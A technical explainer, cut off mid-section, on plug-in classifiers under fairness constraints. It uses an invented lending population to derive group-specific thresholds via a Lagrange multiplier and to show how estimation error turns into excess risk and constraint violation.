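# Plug-in classifiers under fairness constraints: how estimation error becomes excess risk and constraint violation

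## What is a plug-in classifier, and what does a fairness constraint change?

A lender has to approve or refuse each loan applicant. A common method is to use the records of past borrowers to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying, and to approve everyone whose estimate is above one half. Statisticians call this rule a plug-in classifier because it takes the rule that would be best if the true probabilities were known and replaces those probabilities with estimates. If the lender must also satisfy a fairness constraint, such as nearly equal approval rates for two groups, the best rule contains further unknown quantities. The lender has to estimate those as well, and errors in the estimates can reduce accuracy or violate the constraint. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) build a plug-in classifier with fairness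 constraints for decisions with more than two outcomes.

Each loan applicant has features X (income, education, past debts), a group A, which is 1 or 0, and a label Y, which is 1 if they will repay and 0 if they will default. The class probability η_a(x) is the probability that Y = 1 for a person with features x in group a, and η̂_a(x) is the lender's estimate of it. The group share p_a is the proportion of the population in group a, and p_{1,a} is the proportion of the population that is in group a and has label 1. A classifier f uses features and group to make a decision, 1 for approve and 0 for refuse. Its error rate R(f) is the probability that the decision differs from the label, so approving a defaulter and refusing a repayer count equally as errors. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) illustrate their theory with the same lending setting in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded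 Demographic Disparity*, where the group could be race or gender.

The calculations below use an invented population of applicants. Group 1 makes up four fifths of them (p_1 = 0.8), and its class probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. Group 0 makes up the other fifth (p_0 = 0.2), and its class probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. On average, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 repay, so p_{1,1} = 0.48 and p_{1,0} = 0.08.

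Suppose the lender knows every class probability and wants only a low error rate. Approving someone with class probability 0.7 is a mistake with probability 0.3, and refusing them is a mistake with probability 0.7, so approval is better. The same comparison for any applicant gives the optimal rule f*, which approves when η_a(x) is above 1/2. This rule still makes mistakes because people with the same features do not all behave alike. Its error rate in the invented population is 28.75%, the lowest any classifier can achieve.

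A threshold of one half is right only when the two kinds of error count equally. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) considers a lender for whom approving an applicant who would default costs 82/18 times (about four and a half times) as much as refusing one who would repay. The lender breaks even on applicants who repay with probability 82%, and approves those with a higher probability. The lender knows this threshold before looking at any data because it depends only on the costs.

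### What an estimation error costs

The lender's actual rule f̂ approves when η̂_a(x) is above 1/2. Its excess risk is R(f̂) − R(f*), the extra errors it makes because the estimates are imperfect.

Take a single applicant for whom f̂ and f* disagree. If the class probability is 0.53, the optimal rule approves and errs with probability 0.47; the lender refuses and errs with probability 0.53. The disagreement costs 0.06, which is twice the distance from 0.53 to one half. In general it costs 2|η_a(x) − 1/2|, and averaging over the population gives an exact formula:

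R(f̂) − R(f*) = 2 E[ |η_A(X) − 1/2| · 1{f̂ ≠ f*} ]

Here E is the average over applicants, and the last factor is 1 where the two rules disagree and 0 elsewhere.

Now consider when they can disagree at all. One of the two numbers η and η̂ must lie above one half and the other at or below it. The true probability is then no further from one half than it is from its own estimate: |η − 1/2| ≤ |η̂ − η|. Putting the larger quantity into the formula, and then extending the average to everyone, gives

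R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ 2 E|η̂_A(X) − η_A(X)|

The excess risk is at most twice the average absolute error of the estimated probabilities. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) quote this textbook result in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* before improving on it. The bound holds however the lender produced the estimates. It justifies the two-step method, because if the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones on average, the error rate converges to the best possible.

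The bound is also very loose. It counts every estimation error, including the error on an applicant whose true probability is 0.95 and whose estimate is 0.85, even though that applicant gets the loan either way. Only errors that move an estimate across the threshold cause wrong decisions, and an error of a few hundredths can do this only for applicants whose true probability is near the threshold. A wrong decision also matters least for these applicants, because their chance of repaying is close to even.

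Audibert and Tsybakov make this precise with a margin condition, a limit on how many people may be near the threshold. There must be a constant C and an exponent γ ≥ 0 such that, for every distance t > 0,

P( 0 < |η_A(X) − 1/2| ≤ t ) ≤ C t^γ

The margin exponent γ is larger when fewer people have class probabilities close to one half. At γ = 0 the condition imposes no restriction. At γ = 1 the share of people whose class probability is within t of one half shrinks in proportion to t, as it does when class probabilities are spread fairly evenly around one half. In the extreme case, written γ = ∞, nobody's class probability is within some fixed distance of one half unless it is exactly one half, where either decision is equally good.

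Suppose the estimate is off by at most ε for every applicant. A disagreement then requires a class probability within ε of one half, so each disagreement costs at most 2ε. By the margin condition, at most a share C ε^γ of the population is in that band with anything at stake. Multiplying the two gives

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ 2C ε^(1+γ)

One factor of ε comes from the small increase in risk from each wrong decision, and the other γ factors come from the small number of people affected. When γ = ∞, the excess risk is exactly zero once ε is smaller than the empty band.

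The invented population has γ = 1 and C = 2.5. Suppose the lender's estimates are all 0.04 too low and 4,000 applicants mirror the population exactly. The lender now refuses the 200 people whose true class probability is between 0.50 and 0.54. Their average class probability is 0.52, so refusing them adds an average of 0.04 errors per person, or eight in total. The first bound allows 320 extra errors and the margin bound allows 32. Halving the estimation error to 0.02 cuts the extra errors from eight to two, a fourfold reduction consistent with the exponent 1 + γ = 2.

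This benefit has limits. A lender can't choose γ, which depends on the applicants and the features on record. Audibert and Tsybakov also point out that a large γ is hard to reconcile with a class probability that varies smoothly with the features, because a smooth function that crosses one half must stay close to it for some distance. The argument also requires a bound on the error that holds for every applicant. A bound on only the average absolute error brings no gain from the margin. A bound on the root-mean-square error brings some: with γ = 1, the excess risk bound shrinks like that error to the power 4/3, compared with the power 2 for a uniform error. A model's average accuracy is therefore a limited guide to the quality of its decisions, which depends on whether large errors are rare, particularly near the threshold.

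Audibert and Tsybakov proved that plug-in rules can reach very fast rates under the margin condition. The first bound had suggested that these rules improve more slowly with more data than methods that search directly for a classifier with few training errors, but they showed that this is not true in general.

### Two measures of the gap between groups

None of this accounts for who gets the loans. The table shows the decisions for the same 4,000 applicants under the optimal rule f*, which applies a threshold of one half to the true class probabilities.

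| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,200 | 800 |
| Approved | 2,000 (62.5%) | 300 (37.5%) |
| Would repay | 1,920 | 320 |
| Would repay and approved | 1,500 (78.1% of repayers) | 195 (60.9% of repayers) |

The demographic parity gap is the acceptance rate of group 1 minus that of group 0:

P(f = 1 | A = 1) − P(f = 1 | A = 0)

Here it is 25 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people whose true label is 1:

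P(f = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(f = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1)

The gap here is about 17 percentage points. A fairness constraint requires the chosen gap to lie between −δ and δ, where δ is the largest difference allowed. If δ = 0, the rates must be equal, and if δ = 0.05, they may differ by up to five percentage points in either direction.

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity as an alternative to demographic parity. In lending, they explain, it means that people who will repay should have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group. They object to demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving good risks in one group and choosing carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This may happen unintentionally when there is little data on the second group. Second, demographic parity can rule out perfect decisions. If the lender in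 the example could foresee exactly who will repay, it would approve 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, giving a demographic parity gap of 20 points and an equal opportunity gap of zero.

The second complaint is persuasive only if one trusts the labels. Hardt and colleagues themselves warn that the outcome may be measured unreliably or with bias, and any such error also affects equal opportunity. Demographic parity does not use labels, so a lender can measure it on applicants whose repayment record is unknown. To measure equal opportunity, the lender needs labels or estimated class probabilities in their place.

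The choice of constraint can greatly affect how much it reduces profit. Hardt and colleagues analyzed 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups and the 82% break-even point. A single score threshold for everybody kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity kept 92.8%, and demographic parity kept 69.8%. These figures come from one data set and one way of counting profit, and they would be different if the groups had similar scores. Hardt and colleagues also treat the distribution of scores, groups and defaults as known. They say they ignore the effect of finite samples because a few aggregate quantities are easy to estimate when groups and labels are reasonably well balanced. Many populations are not balanced, and then the sampling error needs a separate analysis.

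The decision rule also depends on whether the lender may use group membership when it makes a decision. A group-aware classifier uses both the features and the group, so it can apply a different threshold to each group. A group-blind classifier uses only the features at that point, but Hou and Zhang (2024) stress in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* that the lender may still use group membership in the historical data to build the rule. Regulation or contracts can require group-blind decisions, and Hou and Zhang give the example of the US Supreme Court's ban on the use of race in college admissions.

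Ignoring group membership does not by itself close either gap. Other features often reveal the group, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encoding. In their credit data, among applicants who would not have defaulted, black applicants were much less likely to qualify under the single threshold than white or Asian applicants.

### A threshold that depends on the population

If the optimal rule already has a gap within the allowed δ, the constraint doesn't change it, and the threshold stays at one half. Zeng and colleagues separate this case from the one in which the constraint binds. In a special case between the two, enough applicants are exactly at one half that the lender can meet the constraint by choosing among them, without losing accuracy. In the invented population, the gap is 25 points and there are no such ties, so the lender must lose some accuracy to meet any smaller δ.

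The fair optimal rule is the classifier with the lowest error rate among those that satisfy the constraint. For a group-aware lender, it is again a threshold rule, with one threshold for each group. Under exact demographic parity, the thresholds in the example are 0.54 for group 1 and 0.34 for group 0, and the lender accepts 57.5% of each group. On 4,000 applicants, this rule has an error rate of 29.55% and makes 32 more errors than f*. The constraint itself causes these extra errors, and better estimates cannot remove them, so from here on excess risk means a classifier's error rate minus that of the fair optimal rule.

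The thresholds 0.54 and 0.34 depend on the group shares and on how the class probabilities are distributed in each group. If the two groups were equally large and every class probability stayed the same, the thresholds would be 0.60 and 0.40. A lender who had perfect estimates of every applicant's chance of repaying but the wrong group shares would therefore apply the wrong rule. This can't happen in standard classification, where, as Chzhen, Denis and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (2019), the threshold is "always known beforehand" and the optimal rule needs no information beyond the class probability. Under a fairness constraint, even the set of permissible classifiers depends on the unknown distribution, so the lender must estimate which rules are allowed as well as which of them is best.

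In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate the lowest error rate that any fair classifier could achieve. They also had to estimate the thresholds first, because existing estimators of the lowest possible error rely on the constant threshold of one half.

The proof of the classical bound does not carry over unchanged either, because it compares two rules with the same threshold, and now the estimated thresholds may be wrong too. Zeng and colleagues therefore restate the margin condition to limit how many people are near the new thresholds, 0.54 in one group and 0.34 in the other. They also require that there be enough people near these thresholds. Otherwise, the acceptance rates would hardly respond to a change in threshold, and the data could not determine the right one.

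The lender can now fail by losing accuracy or by breaking the constraint, and an estimation error that breaks the constraint can improve accuracy. Suppose the lender knows the correct thresholds and estimates group 1 perfectly, but its estimates for group 0 are all too low by 0.04. It then refuses everyone in group 0 with a true class probability below 0.38, and that group's acceptance rate falls to 52.5%. The demographic parity gap is five points where the constraint allows none. Yet the lender makes about 11 fewer errors per 4,000 applicants than the fair optimal rule, so its excess risk is negative, because its decisions are now closer to those of the unconstrained optimal rule. If the estimates are instead too high by 0.04, group 0's acceptance rate rises to 62.5%, the gap is five points in the other direction, and the lender makes about 14 more errors than the fair optimal rule. Zeng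 and colleagues conclude that ordinary excess risk is an unsuitable measure here, since a classifier can score well on it by being unfair.

A guarantee for a fair plug-in classifier therefore has to cover both failures, and researchers differ on how strict it should be about the constraint. Chzhen and colleagues, who require exact equal opportunity, show that the expected gap shrinks to zero and the expected error rate approaches the optimum as the samples grow. Hou and Zhang require that, at the lender's actual sample size, the training data yield a classifier whose true gap is within δ with a probability chosen in advance, say 95%. The difference may not matter to a lender with millions of records, but it probably would to one with 200 past borrowers from group 0, because a rule that becomes fair in the limit can still exceed the allowed gap by several points when the sample is that small.

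## What is the optimal rule into which the estimates are plugged?

The thresholds 0.54 and 0.34 come from comparing the errors that different ways of narrowing the gap between the groups would add. A lender who starts from the unconstrained rule f* has a gap of 25 points and can narrow it by refusing some people in group 1 whom f* approves or by approving some people in group 0 whom f* refuses. Every such change adds errors, but some add far fewer than others for the same reduction in the gap.

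Refusing an applicant in group 1 whom f* would approve raises the chance of an error by 2η_1(x) − 1. If the lender does this to a share s of the whole population, group 1's acceptance rate falls by s/p_1. The extra error per unit of gap closed is therefore p_1(2η_1(x) − 1). By the same reasoning, approving an applicant in group 0 whom f* would refuse costs p_0(1 − 2η_0(x)) per unit of gap closed. The lender should make the cheapest changes first and stop when the gap reaches δ. Let λ be the price of the last change it makes. It has then refused everyone in group 1 whose price is below λ and approved everyone in group 0 whose price is below λ, which gives this rule under demographic parity:

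- in group 1, approve when η_1(x) > 1/2 + λ/(2p_1)
- in group 0, approve when η_0(x) > 1/2 − λ/(2p_0)

The number λ is the multiplier. The smaller group's threshold moves further from one half because each decision about one of its members changes the group's acceptance rate by more.

### The same rule from a Lagrange multiplier

The price argument shows where the rule comes from, and a short calculation proves that no other rule beats it. Write f = 1 for approval and f = 0 for refusal. A lender who refuses everybody makes an error on every repayer, and each approval then changes the chance of an error by 1 − 2η. So

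R(f) = P(Y = 1) − E[ (2η_A(X) − 1) f(X, A) ]

The demographic parity gap is also an average over applicants, E[w f], where the weight w is 1/p_1 for people in group 1 and −1/p_0 for people in group 0. Now add to the error rate a charge of λ ≥ 0 for each unit by which the gap exceeds δ:

L(f, λ) = R(f) + λ(gap(f) − δ) = P(Y = 1) − λδ − E[ (2η_A(X) − 1 − λw) f(X, A) ]

The lender can minimize this one applicant at a time, by approving whenever 2η − 1 is greater than λw. That is the pair of thresholds above. Call the resulting classifier f_λ, and suppose λ is such that its gap is exactly δ. Then for any classifier f whose gap is at most δ,

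R(f) ≥ L(f, λ) ≥ L(f_λ, λ) = R(f_λ)

The first step holds because the charge on f is zero or negative, the second because f_λ minimizes L, and the last because the charge on f_λ is zero. (If group 0 had the higher acceptance rate, λ would be negative and the groups would swap roles.)

Chzhen and colleagues use this kind of argument for equal opportunity. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the rule using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result that identifies the hypothesis test that detects the most true effects for a given rate of false alarms. In the fairness problem, accuracy replaces detection and the gap replaces false alarms.

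Finding λ is a search over a single number. As λ rises from zero, group 1's threshold goes up and group 0's goes down, so the gap can only shrink and the error rate can only grow. The right λ is the smallest one that brings the gap within δ. Hou and Zhang characterize it in a second way, as the minimizer of

E[ (2η_A(X) − 1 − λw)_+ ] + δ|λ|

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. For positive λ, the slope of this expression is δ minus the gap of f_λ, so it stops falling exactly when the gap has come down to δ.

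Equal opportunity needs only a different weight. Its gap counts repayers alone, and an applicant with class probability η turns out to be a repayer with probability η. The weight is therefore η_1(x)/p_{1,1} in group 1 and −η_0(x)/p_{1,0} in group 0. Substituting it into the condition 2η − 1 > λw gives

- in group 1, approve when η_1(x)(2 − λ/p_{1,1}) > 1
- in group 0, approve when η_0(x)(2 + λ/p_{1,0}) > 1

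This rule still uses one threshold per group, 1/(2 − λ/p_{1,1}) and 1/(2 + λ/p_{1,0}). Here the constraint multiplies the class probability, whereas under demographic parity it adds a term to the threshold. Zeng and colleagues show that a single threshold per group is optimal for any gap whose weight is linear in the class probability. This includes both constraints above and predictive equality, which compares approval rates among people who would default.

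### Three letters for one number

The literature uses several symbols for the multiplier λ. In their minimax paper, Zeng and colleagues write it as t and give the demographic parity thresholds as 1/2 + t/(2p_1) and 1/2 − t/(2p_0). Chzhen and colleagues write it as θ, and their classifier approves people in group 1 when η_1(x)(2 − θ/p_{1,1}) is at least 1. Hou and Zhang write it as λ, and their classifier approves when 2η − 1 exceeds λφ. Their φ is the weight w, and their groups 1 and 2 are groups 1 and 0 here. All three symbols denote the penalty per unit of gap when the error rate has weight one.

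The value of λ still depends on the constraint, so one computed for demographic parity cannot be used for equal opportunity. Zeng and colleagues print the demographic parity shift as t/p_a in the corollary that lists their rules, but the general formula from which they derive it gives t/(2p_a), which agrees with the other papers.

### The running example, solved

Now let group 0 be one tenth of the applicants instead of one fifth, so that p_1 = 0.9 and p_0 = 0.1. The calculations below keep these shares. The class probabilities are spread as before, and the unconstrained rule still accepts 62.5% and 37.5%, with an error rate of 28.75%.

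With thresholds T_1 and T_0, the acceptance rates are (1 − T_1)/0.8 and (0.8 − T_0)/0.8, which are equal when T_1 − T_0 = 0.2. The threshold formulas give T_1 − T_0 = λ/(2p_1) + λ/(2p_0), which is λ/0.18 with these shares. So λ = 0.036, T_1 = 0.52 and T_0 = 0.32, and the lender accepts 60% of each group.

Among 10,000 applicants, the lender now refuses 225 people in group 1 with class probabilities between 0.50 and 0.52, and approves 225 people in group 0 with class probabilities between 0.32 and 0.50. The refusals add 4.5 errors and the approvals add 40.5, which raises the error rate by 0.45 percentage points, to 29.2%.

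For a larger allowed gap the same steps give λ = 0.144(0.25 − δ), and the error rate rises by 0.072(0.25 − δ)².

| Allowed gap δ | λ | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Acceptance rates | Extra errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.0072 | 0.504 | 0.464 | 62.0% and 42.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.0216 | 0.512 | 0.392 | 61.0% and 51.0% | 16.2 |
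| 0.05 | 0.0288 | 0.516 | 0.356 | 60.5% and 55.5% | 28.8 |
| 0 | 0.0360 | 0.520 | 0.320 | 60.0% and 60.0% | 45.0 |

Exact equal opportunity adds fewer errors in this population. With p_{1,1} = 0.54 and p_{1,0} = 0.04, solving numerically gives λ ≈ 0.024 and thresholds of about 0.511 and 0.384. The lender approves 76.9% of the repayers in each group and makes about 18 extra errors per 10,000. The acceptance rates are about 61% and 52%, so a demographic parity gap of nine points remains.

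### Why λ is the price of the constraint

At δ = 0 the multiplier is 0.036. Allowing the lender a gap of one percentage point would therefore lower the error rate by about 0.036 × 0.01, or 3.6 errors per 10,000. The exact reduction is 3.5 per 10,000, because the multiplier falls as the allowed gap grows. At δ = 0.25 the multiplier is zero, and loosening the constraint further does not lower the error rate.

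The table also shows that errors rise faster as the gap narrows. Reducing the gap from 25 points to 20 adds 1.8 errors, while reducing it from five points to zero adds 16.2, nine times as many. More generally, the lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the allowed gap. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved this for constraints equivalent to a cost-weighted error, and Zeng and colleagues proved it for every gap that is a weighted average of the decisions. Menon and Williamson warn that their proof does not cover the ratio of the two acceptance rates, the measure behind the 80% rule in US employment guidelines. For the difference in rates, though, someone choosing δ can expect the last few points of reduction to add the most errors.

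Under demographic parity, λ is the largest increase in risk per unit of gap removed that the optimal rule accepts, and it cannot exceed the smaller of p_1 and p_0. Refusing an applicant in group 1 with features x raises the risk by p_1(2η_1(x) − 1) per unit of gap removed, which is at most p_1. Approving an applicant in group 0 raises it by at most p_0. If λ were above p_0, the lender would approve everyone in group 0, and if it were above p_1, the lender would refuse everyone in group 1. Either way, group 1 would have no advantage left, so no larger λ is needed. Zeng and colleagues use this range for λ in the minimax paper. In the running example the upper bound is 0.1, nearly three times the actual λ.

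The loss in accuracy reaches this upper bound when the features determine every label. Each class probability is then 0 or 1, so every change replaces a correct decision with a wrong one, and all changes within a group reduce accuracy equally. Menon and Williamson work through a case of this kind and find that accuracy falls linearly as the constraint tightens. Real applicants near the threshold are hard to classify, so the first steps toward parity usually reduce accuracy only slightly.

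Equal opportunity gives a different upper bound on |λ|. Refusing someone in group 1 adds p_{1,1}(2 − 1/η_1(x)) to the error per unit of gap closed, which is at most p_{1,1}. Approving someone in group 0 adds p_{1,0}(1/η_0(x) − 2), which has no upper limit because approving a person who will almost certainly default hardly changes the approval rate among repayers. The bound therefore comes from the favored group alone, and Hou and Zhang state it as |λ| ≤ p_{1,1} when group 1 is favored. In the example, the bound is 0.54, far above the actual |λ| of 0.024.

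Chzhen and colleagues prove a looser range for λ under exact equal opportunity, −2p_{1,0} < λ < 2p_{1,1}. They assume that both groups contain people with class probabilities of at least one half. If λ reached 2p_{1,1}, the rule would refuse everyone in group 1 and still approve some repayers in group 0, so the approval rates could not match. From this they conclude that |λ| ≤ 2. This bound is crude, but it doesn't depend on any unknown quantity, so their algorithm can search between −2 and 2.

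Hou and Zhang also give a bound that holds for many kinds of gap, |λ| ≤ 1/δ. It holds because the total penalty for the gap, |λ|δ, cannot exceed the accuracy gained from the approvals, which is at most 1. The bound is of little use to a group-aware lender who wants a small gap, since it grows without limit as δ approaches zero. For group-blind rules, the multiplier can become that large.

### When the constraint costs nothing, and what ties do

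In the running example, nobody's class probability falls exactly on a threshold, because the probabilities are spread continuously. Many lenders instead use a few credit grades. A lender might have three grades, with repayment probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Group 1 has 50% of its members in the top grade, 20% in the middle and 30% at the bottom. Group 0 has 30%, 10% and 60%, and the group shares are still 0.9 and 0.1.

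Either decision is equally accurate for the middle grade, so the unconstrained optimum is now a whole family of rules that differ only in how they treat it. If the lender approves the middle grade in group 1 and refuses it in group 0, the acceptance rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. If it does the opposite, they are 50% and 40%, a gap of ten. Zeng and colleagues, in the minimax paper, use these two extremes to separate three regimes:

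- If δ is at least 40 points, every unconstrained optimal rule already satisfies the constraint. The constraint is slack and λ = 0.
- If δ is at least 10 but below 40 points, some of the optimal rules satisfy the constraint and others don't. Both thresholds stay at one half and λ = 0, but the lender has to choose its decisions on the middle grade so that the gap is small enough. Accuracy does not suffer.
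- If δ is below 10 points, no unconstrained optimal rule is fair enough. The constraint binds, λ is positive and the lender gives up accuracy.

Without ties at one half, as in the running example, the two extremes coincide and the middle regime disappears.

Ties matter in the binding regime too. Suppose the lender with three grades wants a gap of zero. After it refuses the middle grade in group 1 and approves it in group 0, a gap of ten points remains. Refusing the top grade in group 1 would raise the risk by 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 per unit of gap closed, while approving the bottom grade in group 0 would raise it by only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The smaller value gives λ = 0.04, which puts group 0's threshold at exactly 0.3, the repayment probability of the bottom grade.

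If the lender approves nobody in that grade, the gap is ten points in favor of group 1. If it approves everybody, group 0's acceptance rate rises to 100% and the gap is 50 points in favor of group 0, so no threshold gives equal rates. The lender has to approve one in six applicants in that grade, for example by lot, to bring group 0 up to 50%.

The rule in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) accepts people above their group's threshold, rejects people below it, and accepts people exactly on it with a fixed probability for their group. Any other way of picking one sixth of the tied applicants would have the same error rate and the same gap, so the fair optimal rule is not unique. With a lottery, two applicants with identical records can also get different decisions, which a lender may find hard to defend.

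Much of the theory excludes ties. Chzhen and colleagues assume that the class probabilities in each group have a continuous distribution, and Hou and Zhang assume that nobody is exactly on the boundary. These assumptions are harmless for finely graded scores but restrictive for a lender that uses three grades.

### How the rule became explicit

Researchers knew the general form of the optimal rule before they knew its thresholds. Hardt, Price and Srebro observed in 2016 that the best equal opportunity classifier can be derived from the true class probabilities, but they gave no explicit expression for the threshold, as Chzhen and colleagues point out. In 2017 Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that group-specific thresholds are optimal under several exact fairness constraints, but they did not specify the threshold values either, according to Zeng and colleagues.

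Menon and Williamson (2018) moved from exact to approximate fairness by replacing the constraint with a penalty. The lender decides in advance how much accuracy it will trade for fairness. It then minimizes its error rate minus a multiple of a second error, the error in guessing an applicant's group from the lender's decision. When approvals track group membership more closely, the group is easier to guess, so the second error falls and the objective gets worse. For a group-aware lender, the solution is again one threshold per group.

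Menon and Williamson's trade-off parameter is on a different scale from λ. With equal costs for the two kinds of lending error, and the guessing error weighted to match the demographic parity gap, it equals λ/(2p_0p_1), which is also the distance between the two thresholds. A lender in the running example who sets it to 0.1 gets thresholds of 0.51 and 0.41, and then finds that the gap is 12.5 points. To close the gap, the lender has to raise the parameter to 0.2. Menon and Williamson note that this tuning requires no retraining, since the lender only moves the thresholds on the same estimated probabilities.

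The penalty and the constraint lead to the same family of rules, so for continuous scores the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience, since a regulator or lender will usually have a gap in mind rather than a penalty weight. The choice matters more when scores are tied. For the lender with three grades, the gap jumps from 10 points in one direction to 50 points in the other as the penalty passes the critical value. Exactly at that value, the penalized criterion is the same however many of the tied applicants are approved, so it gives the lender no reason to approve one in six rather than some other share. Menon and Williamson recognize that decisions at the threshold are arbitrary in their formulation and suggest tuning them separately.

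Chzhen and colleagues returned to the constraint in 2019 and gave the missing equation for λ under exact equal opportunity. Schreuder and Chzhen gave the equation for exact demographic parity in 2021. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues gave the rule for any allowed gap, including the case with ties, in a report largely superseded by their 2024 paper on linear constraints. Menon and Williamson had left the effect of a finite sample for future work. An explicit λ made that effect much easier to study, because it was then clear exactly which numbers a lender has to estimate.

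The rule can also be read in terms of the costs of errors, like that of the lender in the first section whose break-even point was 82%. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that a fair optimal classifier also minimizes an unconstrained cost-weighted error, given suitable costs that vary between applicants. The cost of approving a defaulter is the applicant's threshold, and the cost of refusing a repayer is one minus that threshold. For group 0 in the running example, these costs are 0.32 and 0.68, so exact demographic parity has the same effect as treating a wrongful refusal in that group as just over twice as bad as a wrongful approval. In group 1, a wrongful approval is slightly worse than a wrongful refusal.

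With more than two groups, a single multiplier is not enough. Hou and Zhang compare each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate and attach a multiplier to each comparison. The rule keeps its form, but the lender has to search over several multipliers at once instead of adjusting one until the gap is small enough.

### What the lender has to estimate

For two groups, the optimal rule contains the following unknowns.

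| Quantity | Role in the rule | Data that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| η_1(x) and η_0(x) | The lender compares them with the thresholds | Features, groups and labels |
| p_1 and p_0 | They divide the shift between the thresholds under demographic parity | Groups |
| p_{1,1} and p_{1,0} | They do the same under equal opportunity | Groups and labels, or groups and estimated class probabilities |
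| The gap of the unconstrained rule, with its sign | It determines whether the constraint binds and which threshold rises | Features and groups; equal opportunity also needs labels or estimated class probabilities |
| λ | It sets the size of both shifts | The same data as for the gap |
| The approval probability for ties | It settles decisions exactly at a threshold | The same data as for the gap |

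The multiplier λ depends on how the class probabilities are distributed within each group, particularly between one half and the new thresholds. The lender knows that distribution only through its estimates, so an error in η̂ affects the rule twice, once when the lender scores an applicant and once when it computes λ.

Errors in the group shares have a different effect, which depends on how λ is chosen. Suppose the lender in the running example knows every class probability but believes the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. If it chooses λ to equalize the acceptance rates, it gets thresholds of 0.54 and 0.34, which still satisfy the constraint exactly. However, it divides the threshold shift poorly between the groups, so it makes 50 extra errors per 10,000, compared with 45 for the fair optimal rule. If it instead kept λ at the correct value of 0.036 and used the wrong shares in the formulas, the thresholds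 would be 0.5225 and 0.41, and the acceptance rates would differ by about 11 points.

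## How does estimation error turn into excess risk?

Faulty estimates can give a lender negative excess risk, as the first section showed. In the running example with δ = 0, λ = 0.036 and the thresholds are 0.52 for group 1 and 0.32 for group 0. Suppose the lender applies exactly these thresholds and estimates group 1 perfectly, but its estimates for group 0 are all off by 0.05 in the same direction.

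| | Group 0 estimates too low by 0.05 | Group 0 estimates too high by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| True class probability needed for approval in group 0 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Acceptance rates, groups 1 and 0 | 60% and 53.75% | 60% and 66.25% |
| Gap | +0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| Excess risk | −0.0019 | +0.0026 |

Per 10,000 applicants, the lender makes about 19 fewer errors than the fair optimal rule in the first case and about 26 more in the second, although the estimates are equally bad in both.

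### Correcting for the gap

Zeng and colleagues therefore measure a classifier f by its fairness-aware excess risk. For demographic parity, with T_a the fair optimal threshold for group a, it is

d_E(f) = 2 E[ (f − f*)(T_A − η_A(X)) ]

where f* now stands for the fair optimal rule. This is the classical formula for excess risk with the group's own threshold in place of one half. A wrong decision costs twice the distance between the applicant's class probability and that threshold. The measure is never negative: where η is above T, the fair optimal rule approves, so f − f* and T − η are both zero or negative, and below T they are both zero or positive.

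When the constraint binds, the new measure is related to the old one by a simple identity:

d_E(f) = R(f) − R(f*) + λ(gap(f) − δ)

The proof starts by writing both threshold formulas as 2T = 1 + λw, where w is the weight from the previous section. This gives 2(T − η) = (1 − 2η) + λw. Multiplying by f − f* and averaging over applicants turns the 1 − 2η term into R(f) − R(f*) and the λw term into λ times the difference between the two classifiers' gaps. When the constraint binds, the fair optimal rule's gap is exactly δ, which completes the proof. When the constraint is slack, λ is zero and the two measures coincide.

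In the example, the correction is 0.036 × 0.0625 = 0.00225. The fairness-aware excess risk is −0.00194 + 0.00225 = 0.00031 when the estimates are too low and 0.00256 − 0.00225 = 0.00031 when they are too high, or about three errors per 10,000 in both cases.

The identity also shows that d_E(f) equals L(f, λ) − L(f*, λ), the lender's shortfall on the penalized objective used to derive the optimal rule.

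A low fairness-aware excess risk does not mean that the lender complies with the constraint. Both faulty classifiers score 0.0003, yet their gaps exceed six points where the constraint allows none. The correction also penalizes violations in only one direction. The lender whose estimates are too high breaks the constraint in favor of group 0, and the formula lowers its excess risk because its signed gap is below δ. Reports of fairness-aware excess risk should therefore include the gap.

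### Where the two rules can disagree

Let the lender approve when η̂_a(x) is above an estimated threshold T̂_a. Suppose every class probability estimate is within ε_η of the truth and both thresholds are within ε_T. If f* approves an applicant and the lender refuses, then η is above T while η̂ is at or below T̂, so

0 < η − T ≤ (η − η̂) + (T̂ − T) ≤ ε_η + ε_T

The opposite disagreement gives the same limit. The lender can only go wrong on applicants whose true class probability is within ε_η + ε_T of the true threshold. From here the argument is the same as for the classical margin bound, with the margin condition stated around the new thresholds and ε_η + ε_T in place of the probability error alone. It gives

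d_E(f̂) ≤ 2C(ε_η + ε_T)^(1+γ)

In the running example, γ = 1 and C = 2.5, so probability errors of 0.05 with correct thresholds give a bound of 0.0125. The actual excess risk was 0.0003, forty times smaller. The bound is too large by a factor of ten because only group 0's estimates were wrong, by a factor of two because the errors all had the same sign, and by another factor of two because the average affected applicant is half as far from the threshold as the farthest one.

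The threshold error has two sources, since the lender computes T̂_a from an estimated multiplier λ̂ and an estimated group share p̂_a:

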